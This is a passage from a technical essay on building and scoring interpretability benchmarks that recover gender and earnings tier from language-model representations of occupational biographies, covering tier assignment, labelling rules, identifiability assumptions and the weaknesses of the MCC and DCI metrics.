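Three of the twelve occupations change tier, leaving only professors in the medium tier. Since gender affects the label only in that tier, the benchmark would then test the effect of gender only for professors. If the code assigned occupations exactly at the upper cut point to the high tier, the medium tier would be empty.

Counting occupations also has a drawback, because the tiers no longer hold equal numbers of biographies. Under the same assumed shares, the medium tier would hold 49% of the biographies and the other two about 26% each. This is probably acceptable because each tier still contains several occupations.

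Goyal and colleagues don't say which method they used, but their examples fit the first better. They put nurses and accountants in the medium tier, and professors fall between the two in the 2022 figures. Professors and nurses together make up about 34.6% of the corpus, so a medium tier with all three occupations would hold more than a third of the biographies. The other matched occupations they name also have the same tier in the table, with doctors and lawyers high and paralegals low. This is only suggestive, since they may have used another year's figures, in which professors could rank elsewhere.

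Quantiles also depend on which occupations are in the list. Personal trainers and photographers earn less than paralegals. If all ten unmatched occupations did too, twelve of the 28 would rank below paralegals. That is more than a third, so paralegals would move to the medium tier. Goyal and colleagues put paralegals in the low tier, so if their figures were similar, they either ranked some of the ten above paralegals or left some out.

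A builder could avoid this by using fixed amounts. The imagined question in the running example is whether someone earns six figures, so $100,000 would be a natural upper cut point. Psychologists, who are in the medium tier when the 18 matched occupations are split into thirds, would then move to the high tier. But fixed amounts may leave very few occupations in a tier, and their meaning changes as wages rise.

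Either way, tiering exaggerates small differences near a cut point and removes large ones within a tier. For example, teachers and journalists are in different tiers despite being only $2,115 apart, while software engineers and surgeons are in the same tier even though they are more than $120,000 apart.

### What using men's pay removes

Using men's median pay keeps an occupation's mix of men and women from directly affecting its tier. Suppose that in two occupations every man earns $100,000 and every woman earns $80,000. If most workers in the first are women and most in the second are men, the overall medians are $80,000 and $100,000, which could put the occupations in different tiers. The men's median is $100,000 in both, so they get the same tier.

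The same thing happens on a smaller scale with nurses. Their overall median in 2022 was $78,932, close to the women's median of $77,582 because most nurses are women. The men's median was $84,879.

However, this choice makes little difference for the matched occupations. Ranking all 18 by overall median gives the same tiers as ranking them by men's median. Ranking them by women's median, with physicians and surgeons again kept at the top, only swaps architects and psychologists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Women had higher median earnings than men in relatively few occupations* (2019) notes that the gender pay gap is generally larger in better-paid occupations. Men's medians therefore tend to spread occupations further apart, mostly without changing their order. For example, male lawyers earned 2.9 times as much as male paralegals, compared with 2.3 times among women.

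Using men's median pay doesn't make gender independent of earnings tier, because women are still more common in some occupations than in others. Mostly female occupations may also pay men less than similar work elsewhere, which would lower the male median. The medians also don't adjust for age, education or experience, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes about its own comparisons. If male nurses are older than male photographers, for example, age accounts for some of the difference in their pay.

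Using men's pay is sensible but not very important, because the distortion it removes is small here. It also leaves the builder with noisy or missing figures for occupations with few men. Balancing the sample does much more to separate the two factors.

### Recording the decisions

Someone who wanted to rebuild the tiers from scratch would need to know:

- the table, its year, and whether it includes the self-employed;
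- the official category for each of the 28 occupations, and which occupations the builder dropped;
- how the builder filled blank cells and treated figures above the ceiling;
- whether the quantiles count occupations or biographies, the resulting cut points in dollars, and the rule for ties.

Goyal and colleagues name the dataset, state that they used men's medians, and give the two quantiles. They also list a few occupations in each tier. Readers can understand the design from these details but can't reproduce the labels exactly.

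The simplest remedy would be to publish the final tier of each of the 28 occupations. Other researchers could then use the same tiers without repeating the earlier steps. They would need the rest of the record only to check whether the tiers were reasonable, or to test whether a method's score held up under a different but equally defensible choice. Paralegals would be a good test case, since their tier depends so heavily on the table.

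### What an earnings tier adds to the text

The earnings tier depends only on occupation. If $O$ is a person's occupation and $T$ the tier, then $T = f(O)$, where $f$ is the finished list of occupations and tiers. Two attorneys always have the same tier, whatever they earn.

A group's median is a poor guide to what any one person in it earns. In the 2022 data, the median was $162,510 for male lawyers and $134,805 for female lawyers, but a lawyer who earns $60,000 at a small charity is still in the high tier, and a paralegal who earns $90,000 is in the low one. A biography may contain other clues about pay, such as "partner at a large firm" or "recent graduate". If a language model used those clues to estimate each person's income, a learned dimension that followed its estimate would match the tiers less well than one that followed occupation alone, so the method that found it would score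 lower despite having found something the model really computes.

The tier is still useful because it doesn't simply group occupations by subject matter. Attorneys' and paralegals' biographies both mention courts, clients and law schools, but the two occupations are in different tiers, while nurses and accountants share a tier despite having little vocabulary in common. Among the health occupations in the table of twelve, dietitians are low, nurses are medium, and dentists and surgeons are high. A method that only sorted biographies into law, health and education, then guessed the most common tier in each field, would be right for four of the eight occupations in those fields. Goyal and colleagues give a similar reason for the grouping, which is that it tests whether a method finds the factors that affect the outcome "at the appropriate level of abstraction", beyond the semantic cues in the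 biographies.

That argument works against broad topics but less well against narrow ones. A method that could recognise each of the 28 occupations could learn which tier each belongs to without any information about pay. Goyal and colleagues' method is trained on labels that depend on the tier, so it could learn the grouping from them. Finding a dimension that follows the tiers is therefore weak evidence that the language model itself represents earnings.

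Some separate evidence suggests that language models know roughly how occupations rank by pay. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B to recommend salaries for job candidates and compared the results with official medians for the 18 matched occupations. When the prompt gave only a name and an occupation, the correlation was 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 0.94 for Llama 3, although the typical recommendation was off by 16% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for Llama 3. Goyal and colleagues tested different models, and a model that can recommend a salary when asked doesn't necessarily compute anything like an earnings tier whenever it reads a biography. Still, the result makes earnings a more plausible factor to look for than an arbitrary grouping of the same occupations.

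## Writing the rule that turns factors into labels

Each biography now has a gender and an earnings tier. To turn these into a label, the builder writes a labelling rule, a function that takes only the factors as input. Goyal and colleagues modelled theirs on the imagined question of whether the person earns six figures. It sorts the six combinations of tier and gender into four behaviour classes:

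| Earnings tier | Gender | Probability of "yes" (illustrative) | Behaviour class |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Man | 0.90 | High |
| High | Woman | 0.90 | High |
| Medium | Man | 0.65 | Medium, man |
| Medium | Woman | 0.40 | Medium, woman |
| Low | Man | 0.10 | Low |
| Low | Woman | 0.10 | Low |

Goyal and colleagues specify the classes but don't list the probabilities behind them, so the numbers here are only an example. They designed the probabilities so that simple clustering would yield the classes. Suppose each biography's probability varies by up to 0.05 around the value for its row. All the probabilities then fall into four bands (0.05–0.15, 0.35–0.45, 0.60–0.70 and 0.85–0.95) with wide gaps between them. A clustering program given only these numbers, without gender or pay, will find the four classes. A researcher could cluster a real model's probabilities in the same way.

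Gender changes the label only in the medium tier, so a method that learns from the labels has to learn about gender mainly from people in that tier, such as nurses and accountants. In the other tiers, the label gives information about gender only indirectly, because some tiers have more women than others.

### Two assumptions about the rule

Goyal and colleagues use this benchmark to test a method that provably recovers the true factors if the rule satisfies two assumptions, one of which concerns what happens when a single factor changes.

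An interchange intervention takes two biographies from different classes, replaces one factor of the first with the second's value, and applies the rule again. For example, giving a male accountant a male lawyer's earnings tier changes his class from "medium, man" to "high". The intervention changes only the list of factors, so the text of his biography stays the same.

A factor is the causal differentiating concept between two classes if it meets two conditions:

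- **Sufficient:** for at least one pair of biographies, swapping this factor moves the first biography into the second one's class.
- **Necessary:** swapping any other single factor never does so, for any pair of biographies from the two classes.

In symbols, let $f$ be the rule, and let $z_k^{r \leftarrow l}$ be the factors of a biography in class $k$ after its factor $r$ has taken the value from a biography in class $l$. Factor $r$ is the causal differentiating concept between the two classes if

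$$f(z_k^{r \leftarrow l}) = l \ \text{ for some pair}, \qquad f(z_k^{s \leftarrow l}) \neq l \ \text{ for every pair and every } s \neq r$$

The 1-sparse assumption is that every factor is the causal differentiating concept for at least one pair of classes.

The other assumption is that the rule is logit-linear. Each class $c$ has a list of weights $w_c$, its score is the weighted sum of the factors, and a higher score makes the class more probable:

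$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot z)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'} \cdot z)}$$

Goyal and colleagues motivate this by the structure of language models, whose last layer scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of activations. Applying the same form to classes of behaviour and human concepts is a further assumption, which might not hold in a real model.

Under the logit-linear assumption, the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is a weighted sum of the factors. Comparing $m$ classes gives $m - 1$ independent equations of this kind, so the proof requires more classes than factors. A method that matches all the probabilities must then have learned the factors up to an affine transformation, so it may still have blended, stretched or shifted them. The 1-sparse assumption rules out blending. Going from "medium, man" to "medium, woman" changes only one true factor,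 but it would change two dimensions of a blended representation.

### Checking the six combinations by hand

Four classes make six pairs, few enough to check one by one:

| Pair of classes | Does swapping gender alone work? | Does swapping tier alone work? | Causal differentiating concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium men and medium women | Yes | No | Gender |
| High and low | No | Yes | Tier |
| High and medium men | No | Yes, for men | Tier |
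| High and medium women | No | Yes, for women | Tier |
| Low and medium men | No | Yes, for men | Tier |
| Low and medium women | No | Yes, for women | Tier |

Both factors appear in the last column, so the rule satisfies the 1-sparse assumption. Some moves between classes still need two changes. For example, a high-earning woman's biography moves to "medium, man" only if both her tier and her gender change. The definition allows this because a single change has to work for only some of the biographies in a class.

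Tier qualifies for five pairs, but gender qualifies for only one, and changing one probability can remove that pair. If the probability for medium-earning women were 0.10 instead of 0.40, the same as for low earners, clustering would put the two groups in one class, leaving three classes. Either changing a medium-earning man's gender or lowering his tier would then move him into the merged class, so neither change would be necessary. Gender would no longer be the causal differentiating concept for any pair, and the proof would not apply. The guarantee therefore covers a model that gives medium-earning women a probability between those of medium-earning men and low earners, but not a more biased model that gives them the same probability as low earners.

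A yes-or-no label would be even worse. With a cutoff of 0.5, high earners and medium-earning men get "yes" and everyone else gets "no". Either factor can change the answer by itself, so neither is necessary. Two classes are also too few for two factors. The proof applies only if the benchmark uses the finer behaviour classes.

The logit-linear assumption takes a little arithmetic. Let $g$ be 1 for men and −1 for women, and let $t$ be 1, 0 or −1 for the high, medium and low tiers. For some positive number $k$, give the classes these scores:

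$$s_{\text{high}} = 2kt, \qquad s_{\text{medium, man}} = kg, \qquad s_{\text{medium, woman}} = -kg, \qquad s_{\text{low}} = -2kt$$

A high-earning man gets scores of $2k$, $k$, $-k$ and $-2k$, so the label is "high". A medium-earning man gets $0$, $k$, $-k$ and $0$, so the label is "medium, man". The other four combinations also get the correct labels. The score difference between the two medium classes is $2kg$, which depends only on gender, and the difference between "high" and "low" is $4kt$, which depends only on tier.

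With $k = 5$, each biography has about a 99% chance of getting its intended class. This probability approaches 100% as $k$ grows but never reaches it. A rule that assigns each combination a fixed class, as the clustering step does, therefore satisfies the logit-linear assumption only approximately. This small gap between the proof and the benchmark probably matters little in practice.

### When the same team writes the rule and the method

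Goyal and colleagues designed the rule to fit the method. They chose the classes in their fully synthetic data to satisfy the 1-sparse assumption, then used the same two-factor classes for the biographies.

A test built this way can still check whether the method works as the proof predicts. The test isn't trivial, because the rule doesn't determine how a language model encodes gender and pay.

But a good score doesn't show how the method would do under a rule someone else wrote. Keith and colleagues worried that researchers would inadvertently choose recoverable factors, and here the match between rule and method is deliberate. The worry is common in research on causal inference from text. Weld, West and colleagues (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounders with Text*, note that researchers usually test a new method on synthetic data they generated themselves, and that such data often favour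 the method. Wood-Doughty and colleagues add that the builder may leave out conditions that would expose the method's flaws.

As a remedy, Keith and colleagues propose separate teams for data and methods, following the example of a 2016 causal inference competition. For the biographies, one team would choose the factors and write the rule. The others would get the texts and the class labels, but not the factors or the rule, and perhaps not even the number of factors. This would also prevent them from using the true factors to tune their methods, which no one studying a real model could do. Goyal and colleagues did this when they chose the number and size of their network's layers by how well each setting disentangled the true factors on validation data.

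Even with separate teams, the data team could write a rule that no method could undo, such as a yes-or-no label that depends on five factors, and low scores would then be weak evidence about the methods. The data team could help by revealing afterwards which assumptions each dataset satisfied. A single team can get part of the benefit of separate teams by drawing the details of its rule at random, as Wood-Doughty and colleagues did when they averaged each result over 16 randomly drawn combinations of settings.

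### Labelling rules in causal inference from text

The older labelling rules come from causal inference, where researchers instead want a single number, the effect of a treatment (such as a drug) on an outcome (such as recovery). The text matters to them because it may reveal a confounder, so their rules usually simulate the treatment, the outcome or both from a factor of the text.

One approach takes the factor from an article's metadata or content. Keith and colleagues describe three examples. Veitch and colleagues used whether a paper contained fashionable keywords. Another team identified papers with quantitative methods using categories that other researchers had assigned by hand. A third used a topic model, a program that groups words that often occur together, and simulated the treatment and outcome from two points in the model's map of news articles. The hand-assigned categories are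 the safest choice because they don't come from an algorithm that reads the text. A factor taken from a topic model could favor any method that represents texts similarly.

Weld and colleagues put the factor into the text themselves. They took real posting histories from Reddit and Twitter and randomly split the users into two equal groups. To the histories in group 1, they added invented posts about an illness, such as one announcing a diagnosis of leukemia. They then drew treatments and outcomes with fixed probabilities:

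| | Chance of treatment | Chance of the outcome if treated | Chance of the outcome if untreated | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (illness posts) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Group 2 (unchanged) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The groups are the same size, so the true average effect is 0.4. A method that ignored the posts would compare treated with untreated users. The outcome occurs in 90% of treated users and in 82% of untreated users, who are mostly from group 2. The method would therefore estimate an effect of 0.08, a fifth of the true value.

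Because the groups are random, the planted factor is unrelated to anything else in a user's history. Gender in the biographies, by contrast, is correlated with occupation and wording. Planting can leave other traces, though. Group 1's histories are slightly longer, and the invented posts always come last. Weld and colleagues think it unlikely that methods exploited the extra length, because every method struggled to distinguish histories with three invented posts from histories with one. They suggest replacing a random post instead of adding one if later methods get better at this.

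They also tested their own method, a version of BERT adapted to long histories, and it did best on most of their tasks. They warn about this situation, but their tasks also exposed the method's weaknesses. It did worse than simple word counts when the number of invented posts mattered, and worse again when there was little training data.

*Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* simulates a treatment and an outcome for real hospital patients, with a diagnosis as the confounder. It uses the four diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation and hypertension, that a simple word-based classifier could best predict from the clinical notes. This clearly favours factors that are easy to recover, a problem that Katherine Keith, one of the paper's authors, had warned about in 2020. A reasonable defence is that no method can use notes that don't reveal the diagnosis. Even these diagnoses were sometimes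 hard to recover. The method asks two language models whether a patient has the condition, without giving them any labelled examples, and in one test on hypertension they were right only 49% and 52% of the time.

Except for the planted posts, the builder in these cases knows how the factor affects the outcome but not how it affects the text. Wood-Doughty and colleagues raise this objection to the work of Veitch and colleagues, and it also applies to the biographies, because nobody knows exactly how being a woman changed the wording of a particular nurse's biography. Planted posts avoid the problem, but a post is either present or absent, so the strength of the effect can't be adjusted smoothly.

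Wood-Doughty and colleagues solve this by generating the text. They give each value of a hidden binary factor its own ranking of the vocabulary. One setting controls how much the two rankings differ, and another how strongly the generator favours the top-ranked words. In one example, the favoured words were "her", "magic" and "ability". With the second setting at zero, a small version of GPT-2 continued "The child was known for" with a phrase about a role in a Peter Pan film. At 0.6, the continuation was "her ability one ability her magic ability her magic". Controlling the text this way makes it less realistic, especially when the effect is strong.

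The kind of text also changed the results. The true effect was 0.1, and a method that ignored the text would estimate −0.1, an error of 0.2. On sequences from a toy vocabulary of 16 words, all four methods tested had errors of 0.05 or less when the factor influenced the text most strongly. On the GPT-2 text, three of them still had errors of 0.10 to 0.16 at the strongest settings, while the fourth, which had labelled examples of the hidden factor, reached an error of 0.01. Overly simple benchmark text could therefore make most of these methods look much more accurate than they are.

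The approaches differ mainly in how much of the process the builder controls:

| Benchmark | Text | Factor | Does the builder control how the factor affects the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Real biographies | Gender and earnings tier | No |
| Veitch and colleagues | Real papers and posts | Metadata or keywords | No |
| *Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* | Real clinical notes | Real diagnosis | No |
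| Weld and colleagues | Real histories with invented posts | Randomly assigned group | Yes, by adding posts |
| Wood-Doughty and colleagues | Generated | Simulated | Yes, by degrees |

### Rules that would test a method harder

The biographies and the scoring could stay as they are while the rule changes. Several variants would show how much a method depends on each assumption:

| Variant | Example | Logit-linear? | 1-sparse? |
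|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | A tenth of the biographies get a random class | Not quite | Yes, before the noise |
| Interaction | High-earning men and low-earning women share a class; high-earning women and low-earning men share another; medium earners have a third | No | Not for gender |
| Shared extremes | High and low earners share a class; medium-earning men and women keep their own | No | Yes |
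| Merged class | Medium-earning women join the low earners | Yes, approximately | Not for gender |
| A factor that never acts alone | The medium tier keeps only male accountants and female nurses | Yes, approximately | Yes in the rule, but no pair of biographies shows it |
| More factors | A prize, mentioned in a random half of the biographies, splits the "high" class in two | Yes, approximately | Yes |
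| Decoy | A random half of the biographies mention a dog, which the rule ignores | Yes, approximately | Yes, for the real factors |

The most informative variants break only one assumption. If a method does well on the original rule but badly with shared extremes, the likely cause is its reliance on the logit-linear form. If it does badly with the merged class instead, the 1-sparse assumption is the more likely cause.

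The builder can also add noise without breaking the logit-linear assumption by drawing each class from the formula with a smaller $k$, instead of assigning random classes. At $k = 3$, about 95% of high and low earners and 91% of medium earners get their intended class. These noisy labels fit the assumption better than the fixed ones do.

The original rule contains a mild interaction, because gender matters only in the medium tier. The variant in the table reverses the effect of gender between the high and low tiers, which no logit-linear rule can represent. With the coding used above, the weighted sum for a high-earning man is the negative of the sum for a low-earning woman, so no weights can favour the same class for both. Adding a constant doesn't help, because it would have to be positive for one of the two mixed classes and negative for the other.

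If every combination of factors occurs in the data, any factor that matters will change the label on its own in at least one case. To create a factor that never acts alone, the builder therefore has to remove combinations, as in the table, until gender and occupation always change together in the medium tier. Removing most of those combinations, but not all, would be a fairer test. *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for data in which several unknown concepts vary at once, so the method would be a natural candidate for this variant.

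Goyal and colleagues tried three factors, but only in their fully synthetic data. The biographies have labels only for gender and occupation, so a third factor would need new labels or a planted sentence like the posts that Weld and colleagues added. Biographies without a prize could get a neutral sentence of about the same length, to keep lengths similar. A third factor with two values would double the number of combinations to twelve, and the rule would need at least four classes.

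A decoy tests for false discoveries. Weld and colleagues included a similar test, in which the treatment had an effect of +0.9 in one group and −0.9 in the other, so the true average effect was zero. Eight of the nine methods they tested wrongly found an effect. A decoy in the biographies would be stricter in one respect, because it would have no effect on anyone's label. A method that learned a dimension for the dog would have found a real feature of the text that is unrelated to the behaviour the method is supposed to explain.

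## Scoring a method against the known factors

Once every biography has its factors and label, the builder can test a method by giving it a language model's activations and sometimes the behaviour classes. The method returns a few learned dimensions. The builder compares these with gender and earnings tier, which the method wasn't given.

The learned dimensions have no names, and their order and units are arbitrary. The builder therefore needs a score that ignores order and units but falls when a dimension blends two factors. Goyal and colleagues use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and the three DCI scores. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering hidden factors. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, nine on $R^2$ (the share of a factor's variance that a fitted predictor explains) and two on DCI.

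### MCC

Let $z_1, \dots, z_d$ be the true factors and $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_m$ the learned dimensions. MCC pairs each factor with its own dimension, chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation, and takes the average:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left|\,\text{corr}\!\left(z_j, \hat z_{\pi(j)}\right)\right|$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all possible pairings. The sign of a correlation doesn't matter, since a dimension that is high for women and low for men is as good as the reverse. A score of 1 means every factor has a dimension that varies linearly with it. This is recovery up to reordering and rescaling, which Goyal and colleagues prove for their method. Some researchers use Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, instead of the usual Pearson correlation. A dimension then also scores 1 if it follows its factor along a curve that always rises or always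 falls.

The bottom of the scale is harder to interpret. If two factors are uncorrelated with equal variance, and a method returns $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$, each dimension is an equal blend of both factors, so the method hasn't separated them at all. But each dimension has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each factor, so MCC is 0.71, the lowest score that any rotation of the two factors can get.

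### The three DCI scores

For DCI, the builder trains a predictor for each factor, with all the learned dimensions as inputs. Let $R_{ij}$ be how much the predictor for factor $j$ relies on dimension $i$, scaled so that these importances add up to 1 for each factor. The importances come from the sizes of the weights in a linear predictor, or from how much each input improves the trees' splits in a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

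Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, define the scores as follows, with $P_{ij} = R_{ij} / \sum_k R_{ik}$:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i \Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} P_{ij} \log_d P_{ij}\Big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} R_{ik}$$

$$C = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} R_{ij} \log_m R_{ij}\Big), \qquad I = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \left(1 - \text{error}_j\right)$$

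- **Disentanglement ($D$)** is 1 if each dimension helps to predict only one factor, and 0 if each helps equally with all of them. The weight $\rho_i$ makes unused dimensions count for little.
- **Completeness ($C$)** is 1 if each factor depends on only one dimension.
- **Informativeness ($I$)** is 1 if the dimensions together predict every factor perfectly, however blended they are.

Suppose there are two factors, and a dimension's importance splits 0.9 to 0.1 between them. Its disentanglement is

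$$1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 1 - 0.137 - 0.332 = 0.53$$

$D$ falls steeply when a dimension mixes factors even slightly. It is 0.86 when the dimension's importance is split 0.98 to 0.02 between two factors, and 0.53 when the split is 0.9 to 0.1, so a score near 0.5 does not mean that the dimension is half entangled.

A method can score high on disentanglement and low on completeness, or the reverse. Suppose one learned dimension follows pronouns, another follows first names, and a third follows earnings tier. If the gender predictor relies equally on the first two, $D$ is 1 because no dimension is used to predict more than one factor, but completeness for gender is only 0.37. Another method could store the six combinations of gender and tier as six different values of a single dimension and leave a second dimension unused. A forest could predict both factors from the first dimension,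 so $C$ and $I$ would be 1 and $D$ would be 0.

Completeness also depends on how many dimensions the representation has. If a factor is spread evenly over ten dimensions, its completeness is 0 in a ten-dimensional representation but 0.78 in an SAE with 32,768 features. Comparing the completeness of a two-dimensional method with that of a large SAE can therefore be misleading.

Eastwood and colleagues prove guarantees for perfect scores when there are as many dimensions as factors. If $D$, $C$ and $I$ are all 1 and the predictor is linear, the method has recovered the factors up to order and sign, provided every variable is on the same scale. With a suitable nonlinear predictor, each dimension may also be a stretched or curved version of its factor. An informativeness score ($I$) of 1 with a linear predictor guarantees only that the factors can be recovered as weighted sums of the dimensions.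 The proofs don't directly cover random forests, although Eastwood and colleagues consider them a reasonable choice in practice.

### The same blend on both scales

The same representation can have very different MCC and $D$ scores. In the table below, the two factors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the importances come from a linear predictor's weights. Informativeness is 1 in every row.

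| Learned dimensions | Split of importance | MCC | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ and $z_2$ | 1 / 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $z_1 + 0.02z_2$ and $z_2 + 0.02z_1$ | 0.98 / 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| $z_1 + 0.11z_2$ and $z_2 + 0.11z_1$ | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| $z_1 + 0.5z_2$ and $z_2 + 0.5z_1$ | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$ | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

In the fourth row, the method appears nearly successful by MCC but almost a complete failure by $D$. Both scores are correct, but MCC hardly changes for small blends and $D$ hardly distinguishes a moderate blend from a total one, so a reader needs both.

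### Correlated factors raise MCC

The table would look different if the factors were correlated, as gender and occupation are in the biographies. Take the fourth row again, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two factors. Joshi and colleagues derive a formula for this kind of symmetric mixing, which here gives

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1 + 0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25 + \rho}}$$

| Correlation between the factors | MCC |
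|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

The learned dimensions are the same blends of $z_1$ and $z_2$ at every value of $\rho$. MCC rises toward 1 as $\rho$ approaches 1 because $z_2$ becomes more correlated with $z_1$, so mixing $z_2$ into a dimension has less effect on that dimension's correlation with $z_1$.

An even worse representation can score almost as well. If both learned dimensions are $z_1 + z_2$, nobody can recover either factor from them, but their MCC is still 0.71 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.97 when their correlation is 0.9.

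A linear predictor that exactly unmixes the fourth row uses the same weights whatever the correlation, so $D$ stays at 0.08. The builder can also correct MCC by calculating it on test biographies in which gender and tier are independent. The training set doesn't need to be balanced, although a method trained on correlated factors may learn to blend them.

### Testing the scores themselves

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on representations that they constructed by formula. A trained method might score badly because training went wrong, but here they knew exactly how each representation related to the factors, so any misleading score was the fault of the score. Most of their experiments used five factors and 1,000 samples, averaged over five random seeds. They checked four properties that a good score should have:

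| Property | Test | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between factors doesn't change the score | Vary the correlation while keeping the representation fixed | MCC reached up to 0.97 for blended factors |
| The score falls if the method misses a factor, unless that factor is redundant | Remove factors one at a time | MCC stayed at 1.0 with only one of ten factors left |
| Extra dimensions don't change the score | Use up to ten dimensions per factor | MCC fell for separated factors; $D$ rose for blended ones |
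| Pure noise scores about zero | Use random numbers as the representation | MCC reached 0.83 |

No score passed all four tests. $R^2$ did best, passing the first and last and partly passing the second, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it when factors are correlated. That advice is of limited use here because the benchmark is meant to test whether a method separated the factors, and $R^2$ from a linear predictor ignores blending, which is partly why correlation doesn't affect it. All five rows of the earlier table would get an $R^2$ of 1. $R^2$ can show that a method kept the information, but informativeness already measures that.

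For the same reason, the near-zero $D$ they found for moderately blended factors is less of a fault than they suggest. They call it a false negative because the representation still contains all the information. If the aim is one dimension per factor, a low $D$ is correct, though it doesn't show how much the factors are blended.

#### Missing factors

MCC failed the second test because the version tested averages only over the pairs it can form. With one dimension and ten factors, it forms one pair and leaves out the other nine factors. Dividing by the number of factors, as in the formula above, and counting each unmatched factor as zero would lower the score from 1 to 0.1.

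The paper gives conflicting accounts of $D$ in this test. In a proof and the opening summary, $D$ stays at 1 as factors disappear, but the caption to the experiment describes a steady decline. The difference may come from how the importances are scaled. Suppose a method returns one dimension that follows gender and nothing that follows tier. If the importances for each factor must add up to 1, the useless tier predictor still assigns all its importance to the gender dimension, and $D$ is 0. Without that scaling, the importance for tier is about zero, and $D$ is 1. Informativeness falls in both cases, so a builder should always report it with $D$.

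Redundant factors cause the opposite problem. Earnings tier is a function of occupation, so scoring a method against gender, tier and occupation would count tier twice. A dimension that followed occupation perfectly would also predict tier, so $D$ could fall below 1 even if the method made no mistake. Joshi and colleagues prove this for a simpler case, where two factors determine each other. Goyal and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only gender and tier.

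#### Extra dimensions

The third test matters most for SAEs, which have far more features than a benchmark has factors. In one of the constructed representations, several dimensions jointly encoded each factor, and no dimension mixed factors. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to about 0.65 with ten, because MCC counts only one dimension per factor. An SAE that split gender into a pronoun feature and a first-name feature would score lower for the same reason.

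$D$ had the opposite weakness. When every dimension was a blend of several factors, $D$ rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten. One likely reason is that some blends in a large collection happen to be close to a single factor, and the predictors rely on those. A high $D$ for an SAE with thousands of features is therefore weaker evidence than the same $D$ for two dimensions.

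### How high noise can score

The correlation between a factor and a column of random numbers is zero on average, but in any one sample it varies with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. MCC picks the best of $m$ dimensions for each factor, and the largest of $m$ random draws is typically about $\sqrt{2 \log m}$ standard deviations from zero. Noise should therefore score roughly

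$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \log m}{n}}$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The number of factors hardly matters, since each one gets a match of about the same quality.

Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for noise when there were half as many dimensions as samples. In their comparison, the formula gives 0.48 for that case, a value that corresponds to ten dimensions and twenty samples. They attribute the gap to small samples, but that doesn't seem enough to explain it, because with twenty samples the best of ten noise correlations should average only about 0.4. The 0.83 may come from a different setting.

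They recommend distrusting MCC whenever the number of dimensions exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. By their own formula, this ratio isn't enough to determine the risk, because the floor falls when both numbers grow together:

| Case | Dimensions ($m$) | Samples ($n$) | Approximate floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny experiment | 10 | 20 | 0.48 |
| Same ratio, larger experiment | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.08 |
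| Raw activations of a mid-sized model, few texts | 4,096 | 400 | 0.20 |
| Two learned dimensions, biography test set | 2 | 3,000 | 0.02 |
| Large SAE, biography test set | 32,768 | 3,000 | 0.08 |

Noise is therefore a minor problem for the biography benchmark, which has 3,000 test texts, but it would be a serious one for a benchmark with a few dozen hand-labelled texts.

### Factors with only two or three values

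Joshi and colleagues say their study does not cover discrete factors, which take a few separate values, so their numbers don't apply directly to gender and earnings tier. We can work out some of the differences by hand.

A dimension can separate two groups almost perfectly and still have a correlation well below 1. Suppose a learned dimension is centred on 1 for men and −1 for women, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group and equal numbers of both. Guessing gender from its sign would be right 97.7% of the time, but its correlation with gender is 0.89. The half-blended dimensions in the earlier table have the same score, although this dimension does not depend on the other factor at all. For discrete factors, an MCC of 0.89 could therefore come from either blending or harmless variation within groups.

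The builder has to assign numbers to the earnings tiers. Using 0, 1 and 2 puts medium exactly halfway between low and high. If a method placed the tiers at 0, 0.9 and 1, it would distinguish them perfectly, but with equally many examples in each tier, its Pearson correlation would be only 0.91. Spearman correlation is the better choice for tiers because it would be 1 in this case.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoided numbering the categories. They tested SAEs and probes on generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Before calculating MCC, they turned each value into its own yes-or-no variable, such as "positive sentiment". This suits SAEs, which may have a separate feature for each value, but it would be unfair to a method that represents earnings with a single ordered dimension. If the earnings tiers were equally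 common, that dimension would have a correlation of 0.87 with both "high" and "low", and 0 with "medium". A perfect two-dimensional answer, with gender on one dimension and tier on the other, would get an MCC of about 0.79.

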